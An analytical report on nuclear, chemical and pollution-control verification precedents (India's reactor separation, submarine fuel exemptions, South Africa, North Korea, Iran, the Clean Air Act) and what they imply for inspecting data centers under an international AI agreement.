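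India kept eight power reactors closed to inspectors: four at Kaiga, two at Tarapur and two near Madras. It also excluded its fast breeder program at Kalpakkam, which had one small test reactor and a larger prototype under construction. Fast breeders can make more plutonium than they consume. US negotiators had wanted them on the civilian list, but the head of India's Department of Atomic Energy objected publicly. India agreed to shut down CIRUS, one of the two research reactors that had made plutonium for its weapons, but kept the other, Dhruva, running without inspections.

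The plan defined a civilian facility as one that India had determined not to be relevant to its strategic program. India could exclude a building because it stood inside a larger strategic complex, whatever the building was used for. It also kept the sole right to decide whether future reactors were civilian. This was almost pure self-designation, limited only by what other governments would accept in exchange for trade.

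The safeguards agreement that followed took effect in May 2009. It is item-specific, meaning that it covers only what is on a list, which India extends by notifying the IAEA. India cannot withdraw a listed reactor as easily as a nuclear-weapon state can, because safeguards end only when India and the IAEA agree that the reactor is no longer usable for nuclear work. The preamble creates some ambiguity by reserving India's right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop.

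#### What the exempt reactors could make

*Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) estimated that the eight exempt power reactors would produce about 1,250 kilograms of plutonium a year. A rough calculation gives the same result. The reactors generate about 8,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so at 80 percent of that they release about 2.3 million megawatt-days a year. Each tonne of uranium gives about 7,000 megawatt-days before operators replace it, so the reactors use about 330 tonnes a year. Each tonne of spent fuel contains about 3.75 kilograms of plutonium, for a total of about 1,250 kilograms.

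That is more than 150 significant quantities. But this plutonium is reactor-grade, with a mixture of isotopes that makes weapons harder to design and build. To get weapon-grade plutonium from the same reactors, operators would have to remove the fuel after about a seventh of the usual time. Mian and colleagues calculated that one 220-megawatt reactor run this way could make 150 to 200 kilograms a year. It would need roughly 220 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 32.

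The breeder could make weapon-grade plutonium despite the uranium shortage. Its core can run on reactor-grade plutonium from the other exempt reactors, while a surrounding blanket of uranium absorbs neutrons and turns partly into weapon-grade plutonium. Glaser and Ramana (2007), in *Weapon-Grade Plutonium Production Potential in the Indian Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor*, modelled the larger breeder and estimated that it could make up to 140 kilograms a year, enough for 28 weapons at 5 kilograms each. Exempting both the power reactors and the breeder therefore helps a weapons program more than the two exemptions would separately.

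#### Whether the deal helped or hurt

Critics of the deal concentrated on uranium. According to Mian and colleagues, India's mines produced less than 300 tonnes a year, well below what its reactors needed. Once India could import fuel for the civilian reactors, it could keep its own uranium for the exempt ones. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam had argued in 2005 that India should do this by classifying as many power reactors as possible as civilian, running them on imported uranium and saving domestic uranium for weapons.

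By the same rough calculation, the eight reactors that the plan added use about 250 tonnes of uranium a year at 80 percent output. Importing their fuel would free more than enough domestic uranium to run one reactor for weapon-grade plutonium. But the exempt power reactors would also need domestic uranium, about 330 tonnes a year for normal operation. The imports therefore eased the trade-off between weapons and power, but unless India mined more uranium, making weapon-grade plutonium in the exempt reactors would still reduce its electricity supply.

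Defenders of the deal replied that the IAEA would be able to inspect more than before. Without the deal, inspectors would have had access to six of the 22 reactors instead of 14. In 2018 they carried out 47 inspections at 12 Indian facilities, compared with 70 in the five nuclear-weapon states combined. India had also accepted an additional protocol by then. Ashley Tellis, who had advised the US government on the deal, argued in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that India already had enough uranium for a much larger arsenal and had chosen not to build one. If he was right, extra uranium would have little effect on the size of its arsenal.

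The number of inspected reactors is a poor measure of how far the deal restrained India's weapons program, because India opened the reactors that the plan defined as unnecessary to that program. Inspectors there can verify that imported fuel and the plutonium made from it stay out of weapons, which is what the suppliers wanted to know, but they cannot tell what happens to the domestic uranium that the imports replace.

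Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether India has used the exempt power reactors for weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, has put India's weapon-grade plutonium at roughly 0.7 tonnes in recent years, compared with about half a tonne in 2006. This estimate is based mainly on the output of the two research reactors and assumes that the power reactors contributed nothing. The slow growth therefore cannot show whether India used the power reactors for weapons, although it seems to support Tellis.

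India still has the right to decide which of its reactors are civilian. The larger breeder, due in 2010, began loading fuel only in March 2024 and is still outside safeguards. Critics were therefore right about what the exemption allowed, but for almost two decades the reactor that worried them most was not running.

### Fuel for submarines

Even a comprehensive agreement allows some military use of nuclear material. The NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to make nuclear explosives, but it does not forbid them to power warships with reactors. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive agreements, therefore lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that does not involve explosives. The clause is usually Article 14 in actual agreements.

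The state must tell the IAEA about the military activity and promise that the nuclear material will not go into weapons while it is outside safeguards. It must not already have promised to use that material only for peaceful purposes. The state and the IAEA then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA must agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it. In the accounting identity, the material is declared but exempt.

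No state has yet completed such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*, an article on the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are in talks, and the board discussed each country's program as a separate item on 18 November.

Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. In June 2026 the three governments reported that talks on the Article 14 arrangement were continuing (Australian Permanent Mission to the UN, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). The talks covered how to divide the program into zones for nuclear accounting and how to inspect the new facilities and their sites. Inspectors had already visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces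 of undeclared nuclear work.

The AUKUS governments promise more than paragraph 14 requires. They say the IAEA will be able to confirm, at every stage of the submarines' life, that Australia has diverted no declared material, misused no declared facility and hidden no nuclear activity. Confirming this is hardest for fuel inside a submarine at sea. BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026) explains that such fuel can go uninspected for long periods. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told South Korea that he would seek an "ironclad guarantee" against diversion.

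Brazil is building its own submarine and negotiating under Article 13 of a safeguards agreement it shares with Argentina, as InDepthNews notes. It told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin discussions, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). Five years later, neither Australia nor Brazil has a finished arrangement. Brazil has time, because its first nuclear-powered submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026). Construction is still moving ahead, and in December 2026 Jornal do Comércio reported a licence to build the pressure hull.

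South Korea formally asked to start talks in September 2026 and held its first technical meeting with the IAEA in October. It intends to make fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent, well below the level that weapons typically use. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply the material if the IAEA talks went badly. Washington can therefore insist on a strict arrangement. Brazil enriches uranium itself, so foreign suppliers have less influence over its terms.

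The main objection to the clause is that it removes material from inspection in states that promised not to make weapons. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that the three programs will exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards. He expects them to involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it enriched to 93 percent or more. A thousand kilograms at 93 percent contains about 37 significant quantities, which the IAEA sets at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each.

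The UK government replies in *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors, September 2025* (2025) that the drafters of the NPT foresaw naval propulsion and that Article 14 provides for it. That answers the charge that the programs are illegal, but Rauf objects to the rule itself. The safety of a particular arrangement depends on its terms, and none have been finalized yet.

The parties also disagree about who should decide. Currently, Australia and the IAEA negotiate in private, and Grossi then sends the finished arrangement to the board for "appropriate action". China's ambassador, Li Song, wants the board and all IAEA members to discuss and agree on the arrangement first, according to VOA. He has an obvious interest in delaying submarines that could operate against China, but his proposal would make it harder for a state and the inspectorate to settle an exemption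 without the other members.

### Civilian and military labels on data centers

Voluntary offers would be a poor model for an AI agreement meant to restrain the United States and China. Both countries have had them for decades, and either might propose one for its data centers. Light inspection of the five nuclear-weapon states is tolerable because the NPT lets them keep their weapons. An AI agreement would mainly restrict the United States and China, so letting each list the sites open to inspection would let it choose where the restrictions applied.

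A long list of eligible data centers would still narrow the search for hidden ones, but it would be hard to get. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the IAEA's itemised material reports with a possible inventory of data center hardware. She rates the idea's feasibility as low until there is an international body with the power to demand such reports.

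The Indian case points to a problem that inspectors would not notice at the sites they visit. Suppose a government has 300,000 domestically made H100-equivalents, with 200,000 running civilian services and 100,000 at closed military sites. It then buys 200,000 foreign ones on condition that inspectors may visit them. It can run the civilian services on the imports and move the domestic chips they replace to a closed military site, which raises its closed capacity from 100,000 to 300,000.

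Negotiators could prevent this by limiting how much capacity a state may keep at closed sites, which the Indian deal did not do for uranium or plutonium. Inspectors could enforce the limit on new chips without entering the buildings, by counting chips at the factory and again at the gate. This method would not work for chips already inside when the agreement began.

India and South Korea also show that a government might open sites it could have kept closed when it wants something foreign suppliers control. Access to advanced chips could be a similar incentive, particularly while one company makes most of them. It would work on states that depend on imported chips, but not on the United States, and it would work less well on China as China makes more of its own.

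A rule for military sites could follow paragraph 14. A government would declare the number and type of chips that enter a closed building, keep that figure up to date and return the chips to inspection when the military use ends. This would be more precise than MIRI's clause on national security sensitivity, but it would offer less protection for chips than for uranium. Inspectors can measure how much uranium is left in returned submarine fuel, but they can't tell from a returned chip what it computed, and a model trained on it may already be running elsewhere.

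Australia and Brazil have been able to negotiate for years with little risk because neither has a nuclear-powered submarine yet. But military data centers will already be running when an AI agreement takes effect. If the parties postpone the rules for those sites, the sites will be exempt until the rules are agreed, possibly for years.

Baker notes that all the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements replaced weaker ones, which is a reason to accept an incomplete start. Nonproliferation inspections, for example, began with research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a state. But they did not expand automatically. Governments greatly strengthened them after Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, while the number of sites selected under the voluntary offers barely changed between 2014 and 2018. An AI agreement that begins with closed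 military sites should therefore set a date for reviewing them, so that opening them does not depend on someone first discovering a violation.

These cases show what governments asked to keep closed and what those sites could produce, but they can't be used to estimate how often governments would use a military label to hide forbidden AI work. The five nuclear-weapon states broke no promise by making weapons at closed sites, India never promised to stop making them, and nobody has yet operated a submarine under paragraph 14.

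## Inspecting stocks that existed before the rules

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India have never had to show inspectors everything they made in the past. Other states that join the NPT must account for the nuclear material they own when their safeguards agreement begins, and some already had large stocks. Inspectors first verify the starting stock, which becomes the baseline, and then check every later change against it. Any material left out of the baseline stays outside inspection.

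### The initial report and its exemptions

The procedure comes from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text for comprehensive agreements. A state lists its nuclear material as of the end of the month in which the agreement took effect, and sends this initial report within 30 days. Inspectors check it against the state's records and their own measurements. The IAEA then draws up a single inventory that includes material of any origin, so a state cannot exempt plutonium on the grounds that it predates the agreement.

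An initial report can be accurate but incomplete. To check that it is complete, inspectors have to work out how much the state could have produced in earlier years, but the model text requires the state to keep records for only five years.

Under the same text, safeguards procedures do not apply in full to uranium at the mine or the ore plant. A state can also ask the IAEA to exempt material based on its use, such as a few grams of plutonium inside a measuring instrument, or based on its quantity. The table compares the quantity limits with the IAEA's significant quantities.

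| Material | Most that a state can have exempt at once | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90 percent | about 1.1 kg | about 28 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

Plutonium and enriched uranium share one allowance, so a state cannot claim both in full. The allowance is far below what a bomb needs. Ten tonnes of natural uranium is one significant quantity, but a state would have to enrich it or put it through a reactor before using it in a bomb, and it must declare the facilities that do either.

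These limits apply to the whole country, so an owner gains nothing by dividing material among many buildings. The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s but sets no national limit on their total. Negotiators could add one, but only if owners had to report their exempt chips.

A much broader exemption began in the 1970s, when the IAEA offered small quantities protocols to states with little or no nuclear material. As long as a state stayed below the quantity limits and had no material in a nuclear facility, the protocol suspended most of the inspection rules. The state did not have to send an initial report, and inspectors could not make ordinary visits to check that it still qualified, so the arrangement was close to self-designation.

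In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the arrangement was a weakness and changed the standard text. States with a new protocol must send an initial report, accept inspections and tell the IAEA as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. A state that has or plans a facility no longer qualifies. But the board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, so each kept its exemption until it agreed to the change. Saudi Arabia, which was building its first research reactor, gave up its old protocol only in 2024.

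### South Africa's old enrichment plant

According to VERTIC (2021), a London organisation that studies verification, South Africa provides the only practical experience of checking how much material an enrichment program made outside safeguards. Before South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, inspectors had regularly visited only its nuclear power station, a research reactor and a laboratory for handling radioactive material. Kelley (2023), who took part in the later inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that none of the three turned out to have done weapons work.

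South Africa's initial report, in October 1991, declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium that inspectors had never seen. The uranium came from the Pilot Enrichment Plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, which had made it from 1978 to 1989. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the declaration was complete.

Inspectors began by calculating a balance of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. Enrichment divides uranium into a product with more of this isotope and a leftover, depleted uranium, with less. It creates no uranium-235, so the amount that enters a plant should equal the amount in the product and the leftovers, plus any losses. If the total is short, someone may have removed some of the product.

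The first calculation did not balance, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) suggests that poor measurement of depleted uranium may have been the reason. The plant's managers had kept careful accounts of the valuable enriched uranium but had no formal program for measuring the depleted uranium left over, which was worth little. In a plant with 300 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.01 percentage points in its uranium-235 content would throw the balance off by 30 kilograms, more than a significant quantity.

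The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. The plant's managers supplied records of which stages had been running, how much uranium had gone in and, from 1980 onwards, how much electricity the plant had used. Technical problems had stopped the plant for almost two years from August 1979, and its output had varied after that. Any secret production would have had to happen while the plant was running. To hide it, the managers would have had to falsify several sets of records so that they still matched.

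Much of this evidence survived by luck, because the rules require records to be kept for only five years and many of these went back to the mid-1970s. After four more visits, in which it examined many thousands of records, the team had greatly reduced the discrepancy. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the declared uranium was consistent with both what had entered the plant and what the plant could have produced. A discrepancy at a second plant, designed for low enriched uranium, was still unresolved.

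In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then dismantled them. Six months earlier, the inspectors had reported no evidence that the country's declaration was incomplete. The declaration could still have been complete, because workers had finished moving the bombs' uranium back to the atomic energy corporation ten days before the agreement took effect. South Africa then declared the uranium but had no legal duty to say what it had been used for. A baseline for AI that covered only chips would likewise leave out the models that already exist.

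In 1992 the inspectors had even visited the planned test site at Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari. They saw a storage building, took environmental samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but it had dug two shafts for the purpose. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill them with sand and concrete.

#### What the open invitation added

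After the announcement, the government gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the weapons program and, case by case, other places. In *Statement by A S. Minty, Governor for South Africa*, the country's governor on the IAEA board described the access as "any time, any place", which is more than even the Additional Protocol requires. Inspectors could use it to follow up tips and compare what people told them at different sites. Kelley reports that the government granted every request.

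The government did make two exceptions. Inspectors could not investigate the foreign companies and experts that had helped the program, or the military systems that would have delivered the bombs. Kelley, who did the weapons investigation, thinks neither exception hindered the inspectors. They could still complete the uranium account, because neither exception concerned how much uranium South Africa had made or where it had gone.

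The destruction of documents did more damage. Officials finished destroying most of the program's classified papers the day before de Klerk's speech. Inspectors had to rely on brief handwritten lists of dismantled parts, surviving logbooks and a few remaining components for the weapons themselves. They could still account for the highly enriched uranium, because both the corporation that made it and the arms company that built the bombs had recorded the transfers. Nobody had kept such records for the natural and depleted uranium in the experimental devices.

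By Kelley's account, inspectors understood the main facts of the weapons program within six months and finished verifying the correctness of the initial report by 1995. Some waste was so hard to measure that the work lasted until 2012. The IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or accounted for. It did not spend all of those 19 years investigating, since that conclusion also requires an additional protocol, which South Africa signed only in 2002.

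### North Korea's two closed sites

North Korea's initial report, in May 1992, also described past production, but inspectors soon found evidence against its account. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and sent the samples to laboratories abroad.

The laboratories could tell when the plutonium had been separated. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again. After two years, about 9 percent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium in the declared waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium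 that North Korea had shown the inspectors, so there was probably more waste and more plutonium somewhere else.

These results proved that the declaration was wrong but didn't show by how much. Specks on a surface can reveal when someone separated plutonium, but not whether it was grams or kilograms. Inspectors could have estimated the amount from the waste, because reprocessing leaves highly radioactive by-products in proportion to the amount of fuel. US satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like undeclared waste stores, which North Korea appeared to have disguised with soil and trees.

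In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. The model agreement allows one when the information from a state and from routine visits is inadequate. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear program, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The two buildings were a tiny part of Yongbyon, but without inspecting them the IAEA could not tell whether North Korea had made 90 grams of plutonium or, as US intelligence suspected, enough for one or two bombs.

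Inspectors could also have examined the reactor's fuel rods to learn how long they had been inside and whether operators had replaced earlier ones. In 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors record where each had been, which destroyed most of that evidence. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

The IAEA has hardly ever used special inspections. Kelley argues that it has in practice given up the right, because demanding entry to a sovereign state's sites can cause a major crisis. Challenge inspections, like those in the MIRI draft, have a similar weakness. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not request one when a great power protects the suspected violator. For an AI treaty, they propose that unusual computing patterns trigger inspections automatically, so that no government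 has to make the accusation. The inspected state could still refuse entry, as North Korea did, but it would be refusing an inspection triggered by a rule that applies equally to every state.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In Iraq, inspectors had no contradictory samples to make them suspicious. Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s, and inspectors regularly checked its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone. They found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha that they had no right to enter on routine visits.

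Foreign governments already knew some of this. Kelley gives the example of a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim, which US aircraft bombed on the third night of the war because the United States knew that it produced uranium concentrate. The IAEA did not know this, so better access would not have helped its inspectors unless someone had told them where to look.

Iraq's government resisted and deceived the inspectors for years, but they documented its nuclear program. By 2003, according to Kelley, they could thoroughly show that no nuclear program remained. The United States and its allies still invaded Iraq that year. The inspectors had access because of Iraq's military defeat and UN resolutions, conditions that an AI agreement between powerful states could not reproduce.

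In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, based on interviews with former inspectors by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, traces the protocol to the combined experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. A state with a protocol must report its uranium mines, its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, relevant research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit places on 24 hours' notice to resolve questions, or on two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also take environmental samples.

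At Tuwaitha, the protocol would have given inspectors access to the neighbouring buildings. It would have helped less with secret plants elsewhere, because inspectors would still have had to find them. It also applies only to states that choose to accept it. The Tuwaitha case is a reason for an AI agreement to cover a whole data center campus from the start, including halls that the owner says contain ordinary computers.

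### Chemical weapons: declare, then destroy

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is stricter about old stocks. A new member has 30 days to declare all its chemical weapons and every plant that has made them since 1946. It must then destroy the weapons, and destroy or convert the plants, while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

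Once inspectors have watched a shell burn, they no longer need seals, cameras and repeated visits to track it. But destroying declared weapons doesn't show whether a state left others out of its declaration. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in England. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

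The convention also exempts states from declaring chemical weapons that they buried on their own territory before 1977, provided the weapons remain buried, or that they dumped at sea before 1985. Using the buried weapons would require digging them up, which would end the exemption. A similar rule could exempt old chips from further inspection while they stay in sealed storage. Unlike the convention's rule, this one would require counting the chips first, because they are easier to put back into use than shells that have been underground for 50 years.

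Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities, which was only part of what it had. By mid-2014 foreign ships had taken the declared chemicals away, so the government could no longer use them.

The OPCW then set up a team to examine the declaration. Samples from places where Syria had reported no chemical agents contained traces of them, and Syria amended its declaration many times without fully explaining the traces. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. OPCW investigators also concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin bombs in 2017, three years after the declared stock had left the country. The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successors invited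 the inspectors back. In 2025 the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the program.

### Should a production ban cover old stocks?

Governments cannot agree on whether a treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons should cover existing stocks. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, adopted a mandate to negotiate the ban, but more than 30 years later there is still no treaty. Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador who drafted the mandate, left the question of existing stocks open so that everyone could accept the text.

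Pakistan has been the most determined advocate of including stocks. It argues that a ban on new production alone would leave India with a permanently larger supply, which includes plutonium from reactors that India kept out of safeguards. Pakistan has used the forum's consensus rule to block negotiations since 2009. Many states without nuclear weapons also want stocks included, because the United States, Russia, Britain and France stopped making weapons material long ago and have large reserves. A production ban would require almost no change from these four countries and would remove no weapons.

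The nuclear-weapon states and India reply that the mandate is about production. They think a treaty covering stocks would take far longer to negotiate, if they could conclude one at all, and that measuring military material could reveal how their weapons work. Pakistan's critics add that its arguments have given it time to build up its own stock.

Even an owner with full access has serious trouble measuring its stock. When the US government published its plutonium accounts in 1996, the differences between its records and its measured inventory had added up to 2.8 tonnes over half a century. Much of this probably reflects measurement errors and plutonium stuck in equipment, but it equals 350 significant quantities. Foreign inspectors would probably not get a more precise figure. The accounting method that worked for South Africa, which had made enough uranium for seven bombs, would leave enough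 material for hundreds of bombs unaccounted for in the United States.

Exempting old stocks from inspection makes the ban on new production harder to verify. If inspectors found undeclared plutonium, the state could say that it came from the exempt stock. Dating the plutonium by its americium content would help only partly, because a state could remove the americium from old plutonium to make it look new, or claim that it had done so. As a compromise, states could declare their stocks without opening all of them to inspection, and put material they no longer need for weapons under permanent inspection. The declarations would be hard to check, but they would limit how much material a state could later describe as old.

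Plans that track only new chips would give owners the same kind of excuse. An operator with an unexplained model could say it was trained on old, unmonitored chips, and inspectors would have no record to disprove it. This problem would fade faster for chips than for weapons material, which lasts for thousands of years.

### Iran: losing a baseline

Inspectors can also lose a baseline they already have. IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel and the United States then bombed several of those facilities, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

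The last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the total at 9,874.9 kilograms, of which 440.9 kilograms, or about ten significant quantities, were enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the 60 percent material, and the IAEA estimated the rest from past operating records, much as it had in South Africa.

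The figure of 440.9 kilograms is reliable, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check where the uranium is now. The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where an inspected item has been. Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. If inspectors returned and found 400 kilograms, the missing 40.9 kilograms would be about one significant quantity. They would have to determine whether it was under rubble, dispersed by the explosions or hidden.

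Iran's enrichment capacity is even less certain. In 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the attacks led the IAEA to cancel its first visit. A year later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was. By November 2026 it was "increasingly concerned" about the site, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and a rule that requires states to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it, and inspectors have had no access since that month to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. The baseline for centrifuges was therefore already four years out of date when the attacks began in 2025.

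Attempts to restore access have failed so far. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution about Iran's program. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that June and September but no other facility, although the 2025 attacks had left ten of the others undamaged. The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

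In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Grossi has proposed gradual steps towards normal inspections.

Iran argues that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and The Business Times notes that military action twice followed IAEA findings. The IAEA insists that Iran may not suspend its agreement under any circumstances. Whoever is right about the law, a government that expects its declared sites to become targets has a strong reason to hide them. Plan A would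 have to overcome this problem, because it deliberately places new data centers where the rival can destroy them.

### When a late baseline can succeed

South Africa and North Korea both initially gave inspectors nuclear histories that contained discrepancies. South Africa supplied more records and opened more buildings until its discrepancies shrank, whereas North Korea kept inspectors out of the two sites most likely to explain its own. South Africa also had a reason to cooperate, since it had already given up its bombs and wanted other governments to believe that it had. A state that still hopes to win a race in AI would have no such reason, so access to something it wants, such as advanced chips, would have to depend on its cooperation.

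It also helped that the South African enrichment plant had closed. The amount of enriched uranium that inspectors were trying to reconstruct could no longer grow, so they could take two years over it. Data centers will keep running while inspectors count them, so an AI agreement would have to start monitoring current use immediately while inspectors reconstruct past use.

The smaller the hidden stock that would matter, the more precise inspectors need to be. The US plutonium accounts showed a discrepancy of 2.5 percent, or 2.8 tonnes out of about 111 tonnes acquired. The same percentage error in Plan A's chip count would be ten times the size of its covert project. Chip counts could be more accurate because chips, unlike plutonium, have serial numbers, but only if the sales and shipping records survive.

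Governments could protect those records long before they agree on inspections. They could require chip makers, cloud companies and data center owners to keep invoices, serial numbers, electricity bills and logs of large workloads for longer than the five years in the nuclear model. This would cost little and would not require letting foreigners into any building. Keeping records would be more important for chips than it was for uranium, because a used chip carries much less physical evidence of its past. The logs would also cover work done before the agreement.

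The harm an exemption does to a baseline depends on what it hides. South Africa withheld the names of its suppliers, but inspectors did not need them to account for its uranium. North Korea refused access to two buildings that probably held the only remaining means of measuring how much plutonium it had made. Negotiators cannot always tell in advance whether inspectors will need what an exemption covers. They could write the exemption so that it ends when a discrepancy elsewhere points to the closed site, and agree beforehand on what happens if the owner still refuses to open it.

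## Statistical studies of exempted plants and chosen auditors

Nuclear and chemical inspection provides only a handful of cases, each with its own politics. Economists can measure the effect of exemptions in pollution control by comparing hundreds of similar plants, some exempt from a rule and some not. The best-studied example is the US Clean Air Act, which has treated old and new coal-fired power plants differently since 1970.

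### What the Act exempted

The 1970 Act led to a federal limit on sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that harms the lungs and causes acid rain. Large new boilers could emit at most 1.2 pounds of it per million British thermal units of heat. Congress left existing boilers to the states, whose rules were usually more lenient. In 1977 it added New Source Review, a permit process under which large new boilers also had to remove up to 90 percent of their sulfur dioxide.

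In practice this meant installing a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites government estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million, plus about $1 million to $2 million a year to run.

Congress had ordinary reasons for exempting existing plants. Fitting a scrubber to a new plant is cheaper than adding one to an old plant, and changing the rules for finished plants seemed unfair. Existing plants, unlike unbuilt ones, also have owners and workers who can lobby. Stavins's review *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2005; journal version, *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, 2006) adds that established companies may even welcome such a rule because it raises costs for new competitors. Companies that already own many AI chips could favour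 exempting old chips for the same reason.

Lawmakers expected the exemption to end as old plants closed after about 30 years, but they put no end date in the law. According to Bialek and colleagues, more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016) blames the exemption for grave and lasting damage to public health.

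### Why owners keep old plants

Stavins uses a simple model in which an owner runs a machine until the rising cost of maintaining it equals what it earns. Suppose a plant earns $50 million a year after paying for fuel, and its maintenance costs $20 million at first and $1 million more each year. The owner closes it after 30 years. If a new rule makes replacement plants more expensive, companies build fewer of them and the price of electricity rises. The same plant might then earn $55 million a year and be worth running for 35 years.

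The rule can also affect how much each plant runs. Scrubbers are expensive to operate, so a company may run its exempt plants for more hours and its clean ones for fewer. If old plants are much dirtier, a stricter limit on new ones can even increase total pollution for a while.

Congress foresaw that owners might rebuild an old plant piece by piece, so a plant lost its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased its emissions. Routine maintenance did not count. The rule gave owners a reason to avoid useful upgrades, or to describe large ones as maintenance.

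### Arguments over "modification"

The line between maintenance and modification was disputed almost from the start. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that Wisconsin Electric's plan to overhaul several old coal units was a modification, and a court agreed in 1990. Other owners did extensive work without a permit. Bialek and colleagues describe old Duke Energy units that were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. Duke replaced or redesigned parts of them between 1988 and 2000, spending several times what the entire units had originally cost.

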